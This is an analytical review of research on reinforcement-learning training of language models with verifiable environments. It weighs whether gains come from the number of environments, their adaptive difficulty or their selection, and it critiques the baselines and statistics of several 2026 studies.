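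A study of programming offers the most direct comparison between two ways of spending the same data budget. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, trained Qwen3-8B Base, which has 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 synthetic problems. In one version, all 20,000 came from a single environment, called induction, in which the model writes a program that fits a description and some examples. In the other, 5,000 came from induction and 5,000 from each of three more environments:

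- In deduction, the model sees a program and an input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees a program and an output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In fuzzing, it looks for an input that makes a program fail a test.

The mixed run, which trained on four environments, did better than the induction-only run on two maths benchmarks, although none of the training problems were maths problems. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, it was slightly worse at pass@1 but better at pass@10, which allows ten attempts. Its lower pass@1 score is plausible, since induction is the environment most like LiveCodeBench and the mixed run had only a quarter as much training on it. Unlike the mixed run, the induction-only run overfitted to easy programming problems, which hurt its results on medium ones.

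Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the four environments with a larger set of 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The synthetic mixture again did better on maths and on pass@10, both for Qwen3-8B Base and for Llama3.1-8B Instruct. Increasing the number of contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 for the Qwen model helped little, and the scores still levelled off early. But contest problems differ from the synthetic ones in format and difficulty as well as variety, so the comparison between two synthetic sets of equal size is better evidence, although it doesn't show which of the three additions helped with maths.

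Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, for which nobody knows a fast method that always gives the best answer. The reward was higher for better solutions. They then tested the model on five benchmarks covering logic, maths, scientific knowledge and following instructions:

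| Training tasks | Average on five outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.4 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity, because the run with 10 tasks scored higher than the run with 3 despite having 3.3 times less data per task. But the first three tasks provided 2.6 of the 3.2 points gained on average, and the next four added only 0.1. The 0.6-point difference between 3 tasks and 10 comes almost entirely from one maths benchmark, which rose by 1.6 points, and the instruction-following benchmark, which rose by 1.1. The other maths benchmark fell slightly. Without repeated runs, the average difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

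Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, tested a much larger increase, from 50 environments to 300. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 200 steps on 6,400 problems in both cases. The average score across benchmarks in programming, logic, long documents, instruction following and maths rose from 49.2 before training to 50.2 with 50 environments and 50.4 with 300. Using six times as many environments therefore added 0.2 points to the average, and the programming score was lower with 300 environments than with 50.

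### How thinly can a developer spread the practice?

With a fixed budget, adding environments eventually leaves very little practice in each one. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that take images as well as text, gradually increasing the number of environments to 200 while keeping compute fixed. Performance did not rise steadily, and at some environment counts it fell.

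Their results for a 4-billion-parameter model compare training on all 200 environments with training on 30, drawn at random in equal numbers from each category. On held-out environments that require a single answer, the 200-environment model succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time and the 30-environment model 17.9 per cent. On held-out environments that require several moves, they succeeded 8.3 and 7.1 per cent of the time, respectively. Before training, the model scored 9.5 per cent on those, so both kinds of training made it slightly worse.

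The table compares the smallest and largest sets in each study. The third column shows the average number of problems per environment, except in the last row, where it shows how much each environment's share of a fixed compute budget falls.

| Study | Environments | Problems per environment | Effect of the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 1.5B and 7B | 1 → 256 | 51,200 → 200 (at step 400) | Better for all four models |
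| *InternBootcamp*, 7B | 8 → 512 | 4,800 → 125 | Better, with possible overlap |
| Sancaktar and colleagues, 8B | 1 → 4 | 20,000 → 5,000 | Better at maths, mixed at coding |
| Li and colleagues, 7B | 3 → 10 | 5,000 → 1,500 | +0.6 points |
| Xiang and colleagues, 4B | 50 → 300 | 128 → 21 | +0.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, 4B | 30 → 200 | Share falls by 85 per cent | −0.3 and +1.2 points |

The two studies in the bottom rows found no clear benefit. Too little practice in each environment may explain this. The larger set in Xiang and colleagues' study left only about 21 problems for each environment, and Zhu and colleagues say their budget may have left some environments undertrained. But this explanation doesn't fit Xiang and colleagues' results very well, because the benchmark average in their 300-environment run rose quickly, peaked at around 50.5 and then stopped improving. If the model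 had just needed more practice, its score should still have been rising at the end.

Diminishing returns could also produce this pattern, since the studies with little or no gain started from 30 or 50 environments, and those with the clearest gains started from 1 or 8. The clearest gains also appeared on generated problems resembling the training material, so the type of test matters too. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so the table can't show which difference matters most.

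Images probably explain part of the poor result in the last row, and mixing environments seems to lower scores much less when the problems are written. Zhu and colleagues made two versions of one group of environments, identical except that one presented its information as images and the other as text. Training a single model on the whole group, instead of a separate model on each environment, lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2 with images, but only from 70.4 to 69.5 with text.

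### Variety or one good addition?

Even when a larger set does better, one very useful environment could be responsible. In a separate series of runs in *Forge*, Li and colleagues trained the same 7B model on only the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest tour). Its average on the outside benchmarks rose from 50.4 to as much as 52.9, within a point of the result for all ten tasks. The average ranged from 51.5 to 52.9 depending on the proportions of easy, medium and hard tours and whether the model saw them in order of difficulty. Those choices made more difference than going from three tasks to ten.

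Training on ordinary maths problems alone gave 53.9. Combining maths with the ten optimisation tasks gave the best result, 54.2, which is only 0.3 points higher. These figures are consistent with the idea that almost any sensible RL training improves this model by about three points and that the choice of tasks makes only a small difference.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of environments can matter more than the number. They collected 40 attempts at each of their 200 environments and had GPT-5 break each attempt down into abilities, such as identifying the position of a target. This gave 72 core abilities. They then built a training set one environment at a time, always adding the one with the highest value of

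gain = λ₁ × new coverage − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

New coverage counts the abilities a candidate environment would add to the set, with more weight on core ones. Redundancy measures how closely the candidate resembles an environment already in the set. Conflict measures how much the candidate's training updates oppose those from an environment already in the set. The λ values set the weight of each term. Selection stopped when the set covered every core ability, which took 30 environments.

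| Training set, 4B model | Single-answer held-out score | Several-move held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 at random, balanced by category | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 selected, ignoring conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

The 30 selected environments beat the full 200, even with an 8-billion-parameter model, although Zhu and colleagues had based the selection on the smaller one. Thirty environments chosen at random did not do nearly as well, so extra practice in each environment does not fully explain the advantage. When Zhu and colleagues ignored conflict, the method chose 34 environments that still covered all the core abilities, but most of the advantage disappeared, so covering many abilities was not enough. Conflict may matter less for text, where mixing did little harm.

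A developer can also create variety without writing new generators. Xiang and colleagues joined existing environments so that the output of one became the input of the next. For example, a model might have to carry out several operations in sequence and report each intermediate result, or work out the order of operations that leads from a given start to a given end. The 4B model averaged 50.8 when trained on composites of only 50 environments, compared with 50.4 when trained on all 300 without combining them. Composites of all 300 raised the average to 51.9.

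This suggests that the number of generators is a poor measure of variety, since 50 generators can be combined in a very large number of ways. But a composite problem also contains several steps, and the runs matched the number of problems, not the amount of reasoning per problem. The composites may have helped because they were more varied or because each one required more reasoning.

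## What did the head-to-head comparison find, and was it fair?

Zeng and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether a model that has stopped improving gains more from new environments or from further training on its old problems. They took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL, and trained it on all 400 of their environments together. They compared the result with a copy that had continued its original training.

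About 1,100 GPU-hours of training on the new environments raised the model's average score on six public benchmarks by 3.37 points. The copy that kept training on the original problems gained 0.49 points in about 3,600 GPU-hours. The result is striking partly because Zeng and colleagues did not design their environments to resemble the benchmarks. Training on sorting, Sudoku and graph puzzles improved the model's scores in competition maths.

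### Gains on the six benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues published the scores before and after training on the 400 environments:

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 51.93 | 56.51 | +4.58 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 33.96 | 39.84 | +5.88 |
| OMEGA-500 | Maths | 24.15 | 27.75 | +3.60 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad maths | 57.85 | 60.56 | +2.71 |
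| BBEH | Logic | 7.27 | 9.10 | +1.83 |
| LiveCodeBench (pass@8) | Programming | 25.90 | 27.49 | +1.59 |
| Average | | 33.51 | 36.88 | +3.37 |

The 3.37-point gain is based on "after" scores that all come from one saved copy of the model, the last in the experiment, at step 740. The published graphs mark the highest point of each benchmark's curve, and averaging those six peaks would have overstated the gain.

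The two AIME contests account for just over half of the total gain, although they have only 30 questions each. Without them, the average gain is 2.43 points. The 5.88-point rise on AIME 2025 equals fewer than two additional correct answers per attempt, on average. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the AIME gains, since the model answered each question 64 times and the standard error from sampling is at most about 1.1 points per score, but 60 questions are a small sample of mathematics.

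Also, four of the six benchmarks test maths, where the model improved most. Its average gain was 4.19 points on those four and 1.71 on the other two. If maths, logic and programming were weighted equally, the overall gain would be about 2.5 points. That would still be a clear improvement for a model that had apparently stopped learning.

Zeng and colleagues describe the baseline's gain as seven times smaller. That ratio is unreliable because the baseline's gain, 0.49 points, is close to zero and each option had only one long run. If the baseline had gained one point, the ratio would have been about three. The difference between the two gains, 2.88 points, is a better summary.

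### What the extra compute bought

Zeng and colleagues didn't train the baseline themselves. They thank Shizhe Diao and Jian Hu, two NVIDIA researchers who worked on *BroRL*, for supplying it. It was probably a checkpoint from *BroRL*'s control run, in which Liu and colleagues continued ordinary ProRL training with 16 rollouts per problem. That run's first checkpoint came after 225 extra steps, which took 56.3 hours on 64 GPUs, or 3,603 GPU-hours. This identification is inferred, but the acknowledgement and the close match in GPU-hours strongly support it.

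If it is correct, the details of the control run give a fuller picture of how much training each copy received:

| | 400 new environments | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | about 1,100 | about 3,600 |
| Training steps | 740 | 225 |
| Problems per step | 128 | 512 |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 16 |
| Rollouts used in updates | 1.52 million | 1.84 million |
| Rollouts used per GPU-hour | about 1,380 | about 510 |

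The baseline used more than three times as much GPU time but learned from only about 20 per cent more rollouts. Much of the difference in compute therefore comes from how efficiently each system produced usable answers. In the control run, dynamic sampling discarded 59 per cent of the rollouts. Differences in software, hardware and answer length may account for the rest. For example, Zeng and colleagues' system saved unfinished answers and completed them in a later step.

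Training on the new environments was much cheaper overall, which matters to a developer paying for GPUs. But the two copies learned from roughly similar numbers of answers, so the baseline did not get three times as much practice. That makes the comparison closer to an equal test of the training material than it looks from the GPU-hours.

Running the control for longer would probably not have closed the gap, because its maths average had fallen slightly by step 535, after about 8,600 GPU-hours.

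However, the two copies were at different points on their learning curves. The baseline's 3,600 GPU-hours followed more than 20,000 on the same dataset, so each further hour could be expected to add little. The other copy was training on the 400 environments for the first time, and gains usually come fastest on new material. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to continue training a saturated model, but much weaker evidence about which material would have been better from the start, or whether the environments would still produce gains after 20,000 GPU-hours.

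### A broad set with little left to teach

The fixed set already covered five domains, with roughly 136,000 problems, so the baseline does not represent training on a few environments well. Its results show that training on a broad collection can also stop producing gains. The experiment mainly compares training on familiar material with training on new material.

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, measured how much the saturated model could still learn from the original set. Only about 25 per cent of the problems, some 34,000, still produced both right and wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues' environments could keep generating new problems at a suitable difficulty. Some of their advantage may have come from this supply of new problems rather than from the number of environments.

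Lu and colleagues showed that new problems can start the same model improving again without hundreds of hand-built generators. They collected material that RLVR normally can't use because no program can check the answers, such as mathematical proofs and textbook explanations. GPT-5 removed several important reasoning steps from each text and wrote plausible but wrong alternatives. The model then had to pick the missing passage from a list, and a program could check its choice against the original. This produced more than 700,000 problems in maths, programming and science.

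The saturated model got a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 70 per cent of the new problems. That figure probably overstates the problems' value, since a model guessing at random among nine options would get such a mixture in 16 attempts about 85 per cent of the time. The benchmark results are more persuasive. With the new problems added, the model kept improving across 15 benchmarks over another 1,100 GPU-hours, while continued training on the original data brought negligible gains. In science, the model gained 3.48 points with the new problems and 0.13 without them.

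Qwen-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern. It levelled off after about 300 steps on the original data. Further training on that data lowered its average score by 0.79 points, while adding the new problems raised it by 2.27. New problems can also help before a model levels off. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 4B model from its starting point for 200 steps, and training on the mixture with new problems produced higher scores than training on the original data for the same number of steps.

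These problems share one question format and one simple checking method, but their subjects range from chemistry to programming, so they could arguably count as one environment or as thousands of small ones. Either way, they weaken the case for crediting RLVE's gain to the 400 separate generators, because the model also started improving again when trained on these problems, which come from a very different source.

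The same study provides an outside assessment of RLVE. Lu and colleagues found it highly effective in maths but less so in science and coding. This broadly agrees with Zeng and colleagues' own results, which showed larger gains in maths. However, Lu and colleagues compared RLVE with their own dataset, and several of them had also worked on *BroRL*, so they had a stake in the result. No independent team appears to have repeated RLVE's full training run. Zeng and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but the paper's reviews do not appear to be public.

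### Differences in the training recipe

The two copies of the model also trained under different rules, and the most important difference may be the maximum answer length. The limit was 8,192 tokens during the original 3,000 steps. Liu and colleagues raised it to 16,384 for their continued training, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed 24,576 in training and 32,768 on the benchmarks.

A model that has learned to finish within 8,192 tokens could improve at hard maths just by learning to write longer answers, and the RLVE copy's token limit was 50% higher than the baseline's. In the ScaleRL experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, a higher limit raised the performance ceiling without any new training problems. Longer answers might therefore explain part of the gain on AIME, where problems often need long solutions. Training on the original dataset with a 24,576-token limit would test this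 directly.

Several other differences could also have affected the result:

- **Difficulty:** Only the new environments became harder as the model improved.
- **Update formula:** Zeng and colleagues used DAPO. The ProRL recipe used a version of PPO that rescales rewards across the whole batch and periodically resets a reference copy of the model. Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of reward scaling made little difference, so that part is probably minor.
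- **Batch size:** The baseline used four times as many problems per step, while the RLVE copy took more than three times as many steps. Larger batches raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments, so this difference may have favoured the baseline.
- **Partial credit:** Many of the new environments reward answers that are nearly right. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since Zeng and colleagues found that simple right-or-wrong rewards sometimes worked slightly better in small training runs.

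*BroRL* also improved this saturated model by changing the recipe, without adding new task families. Its three averages rose by 1.3 to 2.2 points, and the run took about 11,100 GPU-hours, roughly ten times as many as RLVE. On this evidence, a better recipe can restart progress, but new environments may do so with less compute.

Subtracting BroRL's gains from RLVE's would not isolate the effect of the environments. The two studies share only three benchmarks and score programming differently. Liu and colleagues report pass@1 for code, whereas Zeng and colleagues report pass@8. The gains from changing the recipe and from changing the problems could also overlap, in which case they could not simply be added together.

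Even the shared benchmarks don't line up. Both teams tested the same starting model with the same sampling temperature and similar length limits, but their scores differ by two to three points:

| Benchmark | Starting score, Zeng and colleagues | Starting score, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.93 | 49.58 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.96 | 36.04 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.85 | 60.44 |

These discrepancies are as large as some of the gains being compared, and they go in both directions. Liu and colleagues averaged 16 answers per AIME problem instead of 64, and small differences in prompts or answer-checking software may also matter. It is therefore safer to compare runs scored by the same team, and on that basis RLVE was clearly ahead on average. Comparing across teams would suggest that the original problems worked just as well on AIME 2024, because the control run gained 5.0 points after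 225 steps in Liu and colleagues' scoring, slightly more than the 4.58 that Zeng and colleagues report for RLVE.

### A cleaner test from a different starting point

Zeng and colleagues ran a second comparison that avoids many of these problems. They started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to reason through SFT but had not had any RL for reasoning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult maths problems, with the same algorithm, batch size, answer limit and number of steps.

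The copy trained on environments finished about two points higher on average across the same six benchmarks. Its average rose from 35.1 to 40.2 after 400 steps, with gains ranging from 3.1 points on BBEH to 7.9 on AIME 2025. Training on the fixed dataset, DeepMath-103K, must therefore have raised the average by roughly three points, a substantial improvement, as one would expect for a model at the start of its RL training.

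Saturation is a less likely explanation for this result. In 400 steps, each copy learned from 51,200 problems, about half the number in DeepMath-103K. Even counting the problems that dynamic sampling discarded, the model had probably not trained on the same problems many times. Both copies also started RL from the same point, so neither was continuing to train on a dataset it had already used heavily.

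The advantage varied by benchmark. The copy trained on the environments did consistently better on the programming and logic benchmarks, which is unsurprising because DeepMath-103K contains only maths and many of the environments come from programming contests. It also did better on OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench. On the AIME contests, it did about as well as the other copy, although its best scores were roughly one point higher.

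On the maths tests, training on a collection of puzzles, algorithms and mathematical operations matched or beat training on a large dataset made specifically for mathematical reasoning. Practising the exact subject of a test is evidently not always the best preparation for it, at least for a model of this size and a run of this length.

The environments cover more domains than DeepMath-103K, adjust their difficulty, and contain many distinct kinds of generated problem. Any of these differences could have produced the two-point advantage. A broad fixed dataset would have been a fairer comparison on programming and logic, and maths environments with adaptive difficulty would have helped separate the effects of difficulty and breadth. Equal numbers of training steps also do not guarantee equal compute, since answer lengths and the share of discarded problems can differ.

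### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of the number of environments, a researcher would need to train the same model on a few environments and on many, with the same recipe, adaptive difficulty and answer limit. Both runs would need to be long and scored on public benchmarks. No published experiment appears to do all of this.

Each existing study supplies part of the design. Zeng and colleagues compared 1 to 256 environments but did not use public benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues used public benchmarks but trained for only 200 steps. Sancaktar and colleagues' larger set had only four environments.

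A direct test could start from ProRL-1.5B-v2 and compare several randomly chosen sets of 16 environments with a set of 400, over about 1,100 GPU-hours and using the six benchmarks from the original comparison. If the smaller sets also raised the average score by about three points, the number of environments would explain little of the gain, and fresh problems, adaptive difficulty or longer answers would be better explanations. If the smaller sets raised it much less, the case for environment scaling would be far stronger than it is now.

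Most of the software for this test already exists. Zeng and colleagues have released scripts that train this model on 1, 4, 16, 256 or 400 environments, and others that run the public benchmarks. Three runs on different sets of 16 would take about 3,300 GPU-hours in total if each were as long as the original RLVE run, slightly fewer than the baseline used.

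## Does the gain come from the number of environments, or from their difficulty and mix?

RLVE uses 400 environments and makes each one harder as the model improves, so its 3.37-point gain on public benchmarks may come partly from the rising difficulty as well as from the number of environments. Several experiments, on models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, vary the difficulty or choice of environments while holding the number fixed. Overall, they suggest that the number matters most when a developer starts with a handful of environments, and that difficulty and choice matter more after that.

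### The difficulty rule

RLVE keeps a separate range of difficulty levels for each environment, starting with only level 0. To create a problem, the training code picks an environment at random, then a level at random from that environment's range. Only rollouts at the top level count towards raising it. Once there are at least 128 of them (eight problems with 16 rollouts each), the code raises the top level by one if at least 90 per cent were correct, and resets the counts either way. A range can span at most four levels, so once it has four, each rise also removes the easiest level.

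The sorting environment might progress like this (the scores are invented):

| Check | Range before | Problems needed, on average | Correct at top level | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 121 of 128 (95%) | 0–1 |
| 2 | 0–1 | 16 | 104 of 128 (81%) | 0–1 |
| 3 | 0–1 | 16 | 117 of 128 (91%) | 0–2 |
| 4 | 0–2 | 24 | 119 of 128 (93%) | 0–3 |
| 5 | 0–3 | 32 | 116 of 128 (91%) | 1–4 |

Checks take longer as the range widens, because fewer of the problems come from the top level. The rule sets no maximum. It also never lowers a level, so a model that got worse at sorting would keep receiving the longer lists.

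The model moves on from a level when its success rate reaches 90 per cent, before the level runs out of useful problems. At that rate, 81 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts still contain at least one failure and so provide a training signal.

### Adaptive difficulty against fixed ranges

Zeng and colleagues first tested the rule in single environments by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, where higher levels mean numbers with more digits. One run used the adaptive rule, and the others drew levels evenly from a fixed range of 0 to 1, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100.

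With levels 0 to 1, the effective prompt ratio eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, because the model had mastered everything the environment could generate. In the fixed runs with harder problems, the ratio stayed above zero but well below the adaptive run's, because only a small share of the problems suited the model at any given time. Those runs learned more slowly and scored lower on both the held-out environments and the trained one. On new problems from the trained environment, the adaptive run matched or beat the run with levels 0 to 20, even though that run had the advantage of training on almost exactly the levels tested.

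Two of the fixed ranges are weak baselines, at least for sorting, so the range of 0 to 20 is the more informative comparison. Levels 0 and 1 contain lists of about three numbers. By the published formula, a list at level 100 has about 41,000 numbers, but the model's answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, so roughly the hardest sixth of the levels in the widest range were impossible.

Zeng and colleagues then compared adaptive and fixed difficulty on 256 environments, using four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. By step 400 of adaptive training, the highest difficulty level reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of those levels, yet every model scored higher on the held-out environments with adaptive training. The number of environments can't explain this difference, since both versions used the same 256. The researchers conclude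 that each environment needs its own difficulty setting, because level 5 in one may be far harder than level 5 in another, and that nobody could tune hundreds of them by hand.

However, where the adaptive run reached only level 4, 16 of the 21 fixed levels were harder than any it used. The held-out problems come from levels 0 to 4, so adaptive training may also have stayed closer to the difficulty of the test. A fixed range of 0 to 4 would have been a stronger baseline.

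### Gains beyond 1,000 steps

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combined adaptive difficulty with a much larger pool of 2,739 environments. It used the language model GLM-4.6 to turn programming-contest problems into environments where the model being trained must find the correct output by reasoning, without running a program. The pipeline kept only problems with a single correct answer, checked that several independent solutions agreed on it, and rejected generators whose answers hardly varied.

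SCALER adjusts difficulty after every step:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

The constant β sets the speed of adjustment. Unlike RLVE's rule, this one makes problems easier when accuracy drops below the target. Difficulty can fall between two levels. At 2.3, for example, 70% of problems would come from level 2 and 30% from level 3.

SCALER also limits training to 64 active environments, with one problem from each per step. An environment leaves the active set if its difficulty shows no upward trend over ten steps, if it stays at its maximum difficulty for five steps, or if the model fails every attempt for five steps. A randomly chosen environment replaces it, and the retired one goes back into the pool.

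The researchers compared SCALER with RLVE and two fixed maths datasets. The table gives the average over five benchmarks, three of them in maths.

| Training material | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| MATH (7,500 problems) | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| RLVE | 37.80 | 53.52 |
| SCALER | 40.18 | 54.25 |

RLVE did worse than both fixed datasets on the smaller model, so adaptive environments don't always beat fixed ones. On the larger model, SCALER beat RLVE by only 0.73 points, and it would have trailed without its 4.1-point advantage on one set of competition problems. It trailed RLVE by two points on the logic benchmark, BBEH.

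SCALER's lead is larger on the smaller model, where three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But this lead depends on the settings. When Xu and colleagues let stuck or mastered environments stay for ten steps instead of five, SCALER's average fell from 40.18 to 38.12, below both fixed datasets. They describe SCALER as not very sensitive to such choices, but that seems overstated, since this one removed most of its lead over RLVE.

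SCALER's clearest advantage was that the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the runs on fixed datasets levelled off earlier. Repeated problems don't explain the plateau on DeepMath-103K, because the full 1,300 steps used only 83,200 problems, fewer than the dataset contains. A more likely cause is that many problems were too easy or too hard for the model, although the dataset's narrow subject matter could also be responsible.

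Those extra gains took more compute, with the SCALER run using about 960 GPU-hours, compared with 475 for MATH and 490 for DeepMath-103K. Most of the difference came from longer answers, which averaged about 5,400 tokens in the second half of training, compared with 1,900 for MATH and 2,300 for DeepMath-103K. Harder problems led the model to reason for longer, so adaptive difficulty was partly a way of spending more RL compute per problem. A comparison at equal GPU-hours would be less favourable to SCALER than one at equal steps.

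Xu and colleagues also varied the number of environments, using nested sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739. Every set had adaptive difficulty, and scores still rose with each increase for both models. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse when it sampled at random from the whole pool instead of concentrating on a smaller active set at a time. Random sampling would have given each environment only about 30 problems over a full run. Choosing difficulty at random also lowered the score.

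### Joining environments together

The composites that Xiang and colleagues built by joining environments together raise difficulty in another way. From 300 environments, their method, RACES, produced tens of thousands of composites, which it turned into four kinds of question:

- Carry out a chain of operations and report every intermediate result. The reward is the share of the chain completed before the first mistake.
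- Solve several unrelated problems in one answer, for the average of their scores.
- Put a shuffled set of operations into an order that produces a given result.
- Choose the right operations from a list that includes decoys, and order them.

The 4-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded at the last kind, so the researchers left that kind out of its training. The table shows scores for different pool sizes on programming (LiveCodeBench), logic puzzles (Enigmata), long documents (LongBench-v2), instruction following (IFEval) and competition maths (AIME).

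| Training | Code | Puzzles | Long documents | Instructions | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507)** | | | | | | |
| None | 32.4 | 36.5 | 41.3 | 82.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| 50 separate | 32.7 | 38.6 | 41.6 | 82.9 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| 300 separate | 31.5 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 83.5 | 55.6 | 50.4 |
| 50 composed | 33.2 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 82.8 | 57.0 | 50.8 |
| 300 composed | 34.0 | 39.5 | 42.7 | 85.2 | 58.3 | 51.9 |
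| **14B model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B)** | | | | | | |
| None | 47.2 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 70.6 | 58.5 | 48.2 |
| 300 separate | 46.9 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 69.3 | 59.8 | 48.8 |
| 50 composed | 47.4 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 73.0 | 60.3 | 50.2 |
| 300 composed | 48.8 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 74.6 | 61.7 | 51.3 |

On the 14-billion-parameter model, training on composites of 50 environments beat training on 300 separate ones by 1.4 points. Composing all 300 also helped a second model of that size, Qwen3-14B. Its average score was 58.8 before training, 60.1 after training on the separate environments and 61.1 after training on the composites.

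During training, the 4-billion-parameter model earned more reward on the separate environments than on the composites, and its reward rose faster. But the benchmark average for the run on separate environments soon peaked, while the run on composites was still improving at the end. Part of the higher reward came from easier problems, so reward is a poor measure of how much a model learns that transfers to other tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes a similar gap between reward and test performance in a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 1,516 tool-using environments. Its test pass rate had levelled off by step 40, but its training reward kept rising.

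Much of the benefit of composition could come from difficulty. Xiang and colleagues admitted an environment to the pool only if Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved more than 95 per cent of its sampled problems. Many of the separate problems were therefore probably easy, and chaining easy problems makes them useful again. If the model performs each operation correctly 99 per cent of the time, then with the eight rollouts per problem used here, at least one rollout fails in only 8 per cent of groups for a single operation, compared with 38 per cent for a chain of six.

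Composites also give the model more practice per problem. Each 4-billion-parameter run used 6,400 problems. If the three kinds of question were equally common, a composite averaged about 3.5 operations, so the model practised about 22,000 operations instead of 6,400.

Longer chains helped less than we would expect from this explanation. Runs trained only on chains of a single length, from two to six operations, averaged 50.8, 50.7, 51.0, 51.2 and 50.7. The best of these is 0.7 points below the run that mixed three kinds of question. The mixture may have helped in a way that harder chains alone did not, although differences this small could also be chance.

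### Choice against difficulty

Zhu and colleagues tested the choice of environments and their difficulty together, on models that take images. Every main run used 7,680 training problems. They compared 30 environments selected by their ability-based method with 30 drawn at random, and trained on each set with and without a curriculum. One part of the curriculum works like RLVE's rule, enlarging grids and graphs as the model improves. The other part gives the model written help at first, such as a text description of the image, and withdraws it in stages.

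The table gives scores on 30 held-out environments, with single-answer tasks before the slash and tasks that take several moves after it.

| Model | Random 30 | Random 30 + curriculum | Selected 30 | Selected 30 + curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 17.9 / 7.1 | 18.7 / 9.0 | 21.0 / 12.2 | 22.1 / 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 20.8 / 9.5 | 22.3 / 10.3 | 23.2 / 17.0 | 26.5 / 20.7 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 13.4 / 8.4 | 15.8 / 10.1 | 18.3 / 11.8 | 18.9 / 14.7 |

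All three models did better when trained on the selected set without a curriculum than on the random set with a curriculum. The numbers of environments and problems were the same throughout, so the choice of environments evidently mattered a lot. The main weakness is that Zhu and colleagues appear to have drawn only one random set, which may have been worse than most by chance.

RLVE's rule did little for unfamiliar tasks in this setting. Adding it to the selected set for the 4-billion-parameter model raised the single-answer score from 21.0 to 21.2, well within sampling error, and the several-move score from 12.2 to 13.7. Scores on the trained environments rose more, by 2.2 and 2.8 points. These models often failed because they misread the image, and a smaller grid only partly solves that problem.

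Choosing environments for dissimilar task descriptions also did little. With the 30 most dissimilar environments, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 16.3 and 8.3, no better overall than with the random set. Choosing by differences in the environments' code gave 18.6 and 9.9.

Training on more problems narrowed the gap between the full pool and the selected set. The full pool has 170 environments once the held-out ones are removed, so 7,680 problems allow only about 45 per environment. Zhu and colleagues raised this to 256, the same as in the selected set. The full pool's single-answer score rose from 17.6 to 20.5, close to the selected set's 21.0, but its several-move score rose only from 8.3 to 9.8, compared with 12.2 for the selected set. Too little practice in each environment therefore explains much of the full pool's lower score on single-answer tasks. Even with 5.7 times as many problems,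 though, the full pool produced a slightly worse model than the selected set.

How developers generate environments can matter too. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a study of command-line agents, compared four methods that each supplied 100 environments. The best method raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on one benchmark from 40.0 to 49.2 per cent. The runner-up achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 46.8 per cent.

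### Whether ScaleRL's findings conflict with this

Khatri and colleagues found that a data curriculum mainly changes how efficiently a model approaches its performance ceiling and has little effect on the ceiling itself. This is compatible with the claim that adaptive difficulty prevents saturation, although the two seem to conflict.

The ScaleRL curriculum works within a fixed dataset by dropping problems that the model almost always solves, whereas an adaptive environment generates new, harder problems. In the sorting experiment with levels 0 and 1, no reordering could have helped for long, because every available list had about three numbers and the model had learned to sort them all. ScaleRL's curve is fitted to one dataset at a time, so it doesn't cover a generator that keeps moving to new levels.

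RLVE's test on 256 environments is closer to the ScaleRL case. The fixed range already included every difficulty level the adaptive run reached, so the adaptive rule mostly changed how often each level came up. The adaptive run might have been ahead after 400 steps only because it learned faster, and a longer run on the fixed range might have caught up.

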